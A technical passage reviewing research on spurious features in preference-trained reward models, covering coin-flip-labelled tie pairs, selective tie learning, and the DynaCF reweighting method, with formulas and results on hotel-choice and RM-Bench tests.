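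A spurious feature can also follow the recorded winner, as colour follows the recorded label in Colored MNIST. This may have happened in another linear simulation. Its labels depend only on the relevant features, yet when the researchers reversed the sign of the spurious features, accuracy levelled off just below 50% as the training set grew to 50,000 pairs. With that much data, correlation with the relevant features alone would not make accuracy so low, so the spurious features probably carried extra information about the winner.

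The data may also fail to separate two features. In a simulated reward model, one relevant feature and the spurious feature always differ together. If both weights start at zero, they stay equal throughout training because every update changes them by the same amount.

Even with ideal labels, a model can have spurious weight if training stops early. In the two-feature example, starting from zero, the spurious weight at time $t$ (the learning rate times the number of steps) is

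$$w_s(t) = 0.2\left(e^{-0.05t} - e^{-0.45t}\right).$$

The spurious feature's weight rises to 0.14 at about $t = 5.5$, when the relevant feature's weight is only 0.23, and then slowly declines. The model first learns the direction in which both features increase together, because responses vary most along it, and takes nine times as long to learn the direction that distinguishes them.

Moya and colleagues also simulated this ideal case. The spurious weights rose above the predicted level, then drifted down, but were still above it after 15,000 steps. The researchers attribute the difference to scores that had grown too large for the linear approximation, but unfinished training would produce the same pattern.

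Limited data adds a random error to the spurious weight, with a typical size of $2/(\beta\sqrt{n(1-\rho^2)})$ for $n$ pairs. In the example, this is 0.11 with 1,000 pairs and 0.01 with 100,000. More data shrinks this error, but not the spurious weight that arises when annotators favour the spurious feature or when the feature adds information about quality.

Preference data for chatbots probably meet several of these conditions. Annotators favour longer responses, and no model can measure quality perfectly from a response. This makes it plausible that collecting more preferences of the same kind will not remove the reliance on spurious features, as the paper concludes, although its theorem does not prove this for ideal labels.

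### Coin-flip labels on ties

A useful tie contains two responses of equal quality that differ in spurious features, such as a concise answer and a padded version of it. *Tie training* adds such pairs to the ordinary preferences and picks each winner by a coin flip, without changing the loss function.

Suppose the model scores the padded answer higher by $m$. Averaged over the coin flip, the loss on the pair is

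$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1+e^{-m}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1+e^{m}\right),$$

which is lowest at $m = 0$. At $m = 2$, a label that favours the concise answer pushes against the model's preference with a strength of 0.88, and a label that favours the padded one pushes the other way with 0.12. The model therefore loses its preference for padding. The relevant features are equal in the two answers, so the tie exerts no direct push on their weights.

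Labelling a tie by coin flip is label noise at a rate of 50%. At that rate, the balance point in Huang and colleagues' theory of fresh flips is zero. Such noise would destroy the evidence about quality in an ordinary pair, but a tie contains no such evidence.

Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs in the mixture, $\lambda_0$ the mean square of the spurious difference in ordinary pairs, and $\sigma^2$ the same quantity in ties. Moya and colleagues prove that when the spurious features are uncorrelated with one another and equally variable in both kinds of pair, ties multiply the size of the spurious weights by at most

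$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}.$$

With 25% ties and a variance ratio $\sigma^2/\lambda_0$ of 5, the formula gives $0.75/(0.75+1.25) = 0.375$. The measured reduction followed the formula in the paper's linear simulations.

The effect depends on which labels are random. Replacing a quarter of the ordinary labels with coin flips instead, which is equivalent to a noise rate of 12.5%, would multiply every weight by 0.75 and leave the balance between relevant and spurious features unchanged.

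The proof requires a stability condition, which excludes ties that strengthen the forces behind the spurious weights. Solving the same equations for a single spurious feature shows that the condition is unnecessary in that case. The exact factor has $\lambda_0(1-\rho^2)$ instead of $\lambda_0$, so it is 0.18 for the correlation of 0.8 in the earlier example. Random flips in the ordinary labels do not change this factor.

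With ideal labels, ties help only if training stops early, because full training brings the spurious weight to zero even without them. In the two-feature example, 25% ties with a variance ratio of 5 would halve the spurious weight's peak, from 0.14 to 0.07, and make the weight fade about two and a half times as fast.

### Results on a small network and a language model

Moya and colleagues tested the small network on data in which the spurious features pointed the wrong way. After training on ordinary pairs, its accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. With 25% ties, accuracy rose to about 70%. The ties made little difference in small training sets, where errors from limited data dominate.

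They also measured reliance on spurious features directly, by reversing those features in a response and recording how much its score changed. The change shrank sharply as the share of ties grew.

In the language-model test, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO on 5,000 synthetic choices between two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determine which hotel is better. Seven other details, including street number, building age and lobby size, have no effect on which is better, but in training the better hotel almost always has the more attractive details. A network may therefore learn to treat a large lobby as a sign of the better hotel before it learns to weigh the four features that matter.

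The table gives accuracy on test data that keep this correlation, remove it or reverse it. In each run with ties, they make up 30% of the training data. In "contrasting" ties, one hotel, chosen at random, has very attractive details and the other has very unattractive ones. In all other ties, the details follow the small remaining difference in quality.

| Training data | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
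|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties, none contrasting | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With ties, 10% contrasting | 90.8% | 84.1% | 81.7% |
| With ties, 25% contrasting | 89.4% | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| With ties, all contrasting | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Contrasting ties raised accuracy by 22.5 points when the correlation was reversed, without lowering it on the original kind of data. In a separate series of runs, the first 10% of ties produced half of that gain.

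The ties were added to the 5,000 ordinary pairs, so these models also trained for more steps. Extra training could explain some of the improvement, especially if the original run stopped while its spurious weights were still high. But it cannot explain why contrasting ties beat the same number of other ties by almost 10 points when the correlation was reversed. The two kinds of tie differed by only one point when the correlation was removed.

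The last model does better with a reversed correlation than with none, possibly because it still relies somewhat on the details. Reversed details reduce every difference in quality roughly in proportion, so the better hotel can still rank higher, whereas random details sometimes outweigh a small difference. The model is probably not indifferent to lobby size, and its 82.9% is the better indication of how much reliance remains.

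### Who decides that two responses are tied?

Moya and colleagues argue that ties need not be exact, as long as the difference in relevant features is small compared with the difference in spurious ones. This is their reply to the objection that finding ties requires a good judge of quality, which a developer could have used to collect better labels instead. In a linear simulation where the relevant and spurious differences had variances of 0.1 and 5 respectively, near-ties still reduced the spurious weights and brought the relevant weights closer to their correct values.

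This answers the objection for random mistakes, since the simulation drew the two differences independently, but a bias shared by the judge and the annotators links them. Suppose the judge, like the annotators in the earlier example, treats a longer response as if it had an extra half point. When this judge rates a long and a short response as equal, the long one is actually half a point worse. Coin-flip labels train the model to score the two equally, which pushes the reward for length towards half a point instead of zero.

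Such ties can still improve a model whose ordinary labels came from annotators who were hastier and more biased than the judge, but they cannot make the model less biased than the judge. A developer might instead ask the judge which of two nearly equal responses is slightly better, but length is most likely to sway the judge in such close comparisons.

Developers who know the spurious feature can construct ties by changing it in a response and keeping the content the same. If they only suspect certain features, such as verbosity or formatting, they can rewrite responses to vary each one. They can also collect ties by letting annotators mark two responses as equally good, and these pairs may differ in features nobody had thought of.

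### Which ties help most?

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) examines how to choose among many candidate ties. A tie whose two responses get the same score from the model has no average effect, because its two possible labels push equally hard in opposite directions. The average push grows with the score difference $m$, in proportion to $\tanh(m/2)$. This suggests training a model on the ordinary pairs, using it to score the candidates, and keeping the ties with the largest score differences. Under a Gaussian model of the ties, this rule gives, to a first approximation, the largest expected reduction in spurious reliance of any rule that uses only the scores.

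The researchers tested it on a new version of the hotel task. They measured sensitivity to the spurious details as the mean squared score difference on a separate set of ties. The table shows results for the same Llama model with a pool of 2,000 ties.

| Ties added | Accuracy, correlation reversed | Accuracy, correlation removed | Sensitivity to details |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 73.4% | 27.4 |
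| 500 at random | 74.6% | 85.7% | 5.1 |
| 500 with the largest differences | 92.1% | 92.9% | 1.4 |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 95.8% | 0.5 |

Here all the measures agree, so the higher accuracy reflects weaker reliance on the spurious details, not a reversed preference for shabby hotels. This version also breaks the cancellation, because the spurious details carry part of the information about quality that the relevant details leave out. Each hotel's quality includes a random term that its description does not state, and the spurious details usually follow total quality.

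In a second task, the model had to prefer safe responses to unsafe ones, and the safe response usually contained more copies of an emoji. When this correlation was reversed, accuracy was 68.4% with 500 selected ties and 59.3% with 500 random ones. Using the whole pool of ties lowered accuracy on data with the original correlation from 96.1% to 92.6%. Some loss is expected when the spurious feature helps predict the training labels.

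When the researchers continued training an existing model with all 2,000 hotel ties instead of starting afresh, accuracy without the correlation rose to 86.9%, but sensitivity to lobby size also rose, from 27.4 to 32.7. One possible reason is that continued training enlarged all the score differences, including those due to quality. This measure of sensitivity has no fixed scale, so a model can become more sensitive to lobby size in absolute terms even as lobby size determines fewer of its choices.

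These ties preserved the relevant content by construction. If the ties came from fallible judges, the selection rule could backfire. A large score difference might mean that the model rewards padding, or that it detected a real difference in quality that the judge missed. In the second case, selecting the largest differences would collect false ties, much as selecting images with a high loss collects mislabelled ones.

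### Reweighting ordinary pairs

A developer can also reduce the influence of suspicious pairs without adding any ties. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, rewrite the chosen response in each pair by fixed rules that alter formatting, verbosity, tone or stock phrases and try to preserve the content. During training, they check how the current reward model reacts. Its sensitivity $s$ on a pair is the average change in the score gap, plus a penalty for rewrites that make the rejected response win. The pair's loss gets a weight of

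$$\max(0.1,\; 1-s).$$

They trained reward models on HelpSteer3 preferences and tested them on RM-Bench, where style favors the worse response in the hard pairs. The last two columns show values calculated with the agreement formulas from the previous section.

| Model | Training | Easy | Hard | Agrees with quality | Agrees with style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Bradley–Terry | 91.3% | 41.3% | 66.3% | 75.0% |
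| Qwen3-4B | DynaCF | 91.1% | 50.0% | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Bradley–Terry | 90.3% | 49.8% | 70.1% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | DynaCF | 90.4% | 54.4% | 72.4% | 68.0% |

Both models followed quality more and style less, which is stronger evidence than a rise in overall accuracy. Liu and colleagues also found that rewrites changed the scores less after DynaCF training. That check uses the same kind of rewrites as the training weights, so RM-Bench is the more independent test.

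Computing the sensitivities only once, before training, reduced accuracy on hard pairs to 38.5%, below that of ordinary training. An untrained reward model has not learned the shortcuts that the weights are meant to counter.

DynaCF does not distinguish correct labels from wrong ones, so a well-formatted answer that deserved to win still loses weight if the current model scores it highly for its formatting. The weights also depend on the scale of the scores, so pairs with large score gaps may lose influence partly because all changes in their scores are larger. Weighting pairs by the size of the gap alone would be a useful control.

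Developers can also reweight preference pairs towards a specific change they want in a reward model's behaviour. *Selective Tie Learning* describes related work by George Wang, Elizabeth Donoway and Daniel Murfet, who do this using *susceptibilities*, which estimate how a model would respond to small changes in its training data. Developers must be able to measure an unwanted behaviour, such as a preference for the longer of two equally good responses, before they can correct it this way.

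SelectiveRM, which Pan and colleagues developed for noisy preferences, uses optimal transport to limit the influence of labels that look wrong. It addresses label errors rather than reliance on a particular feature, so higher accuracy after this filtering would not show that a reward model depends less on length. Like Cleanlab's flags, SelectiveRM would probably miss labels that consistently reward length.
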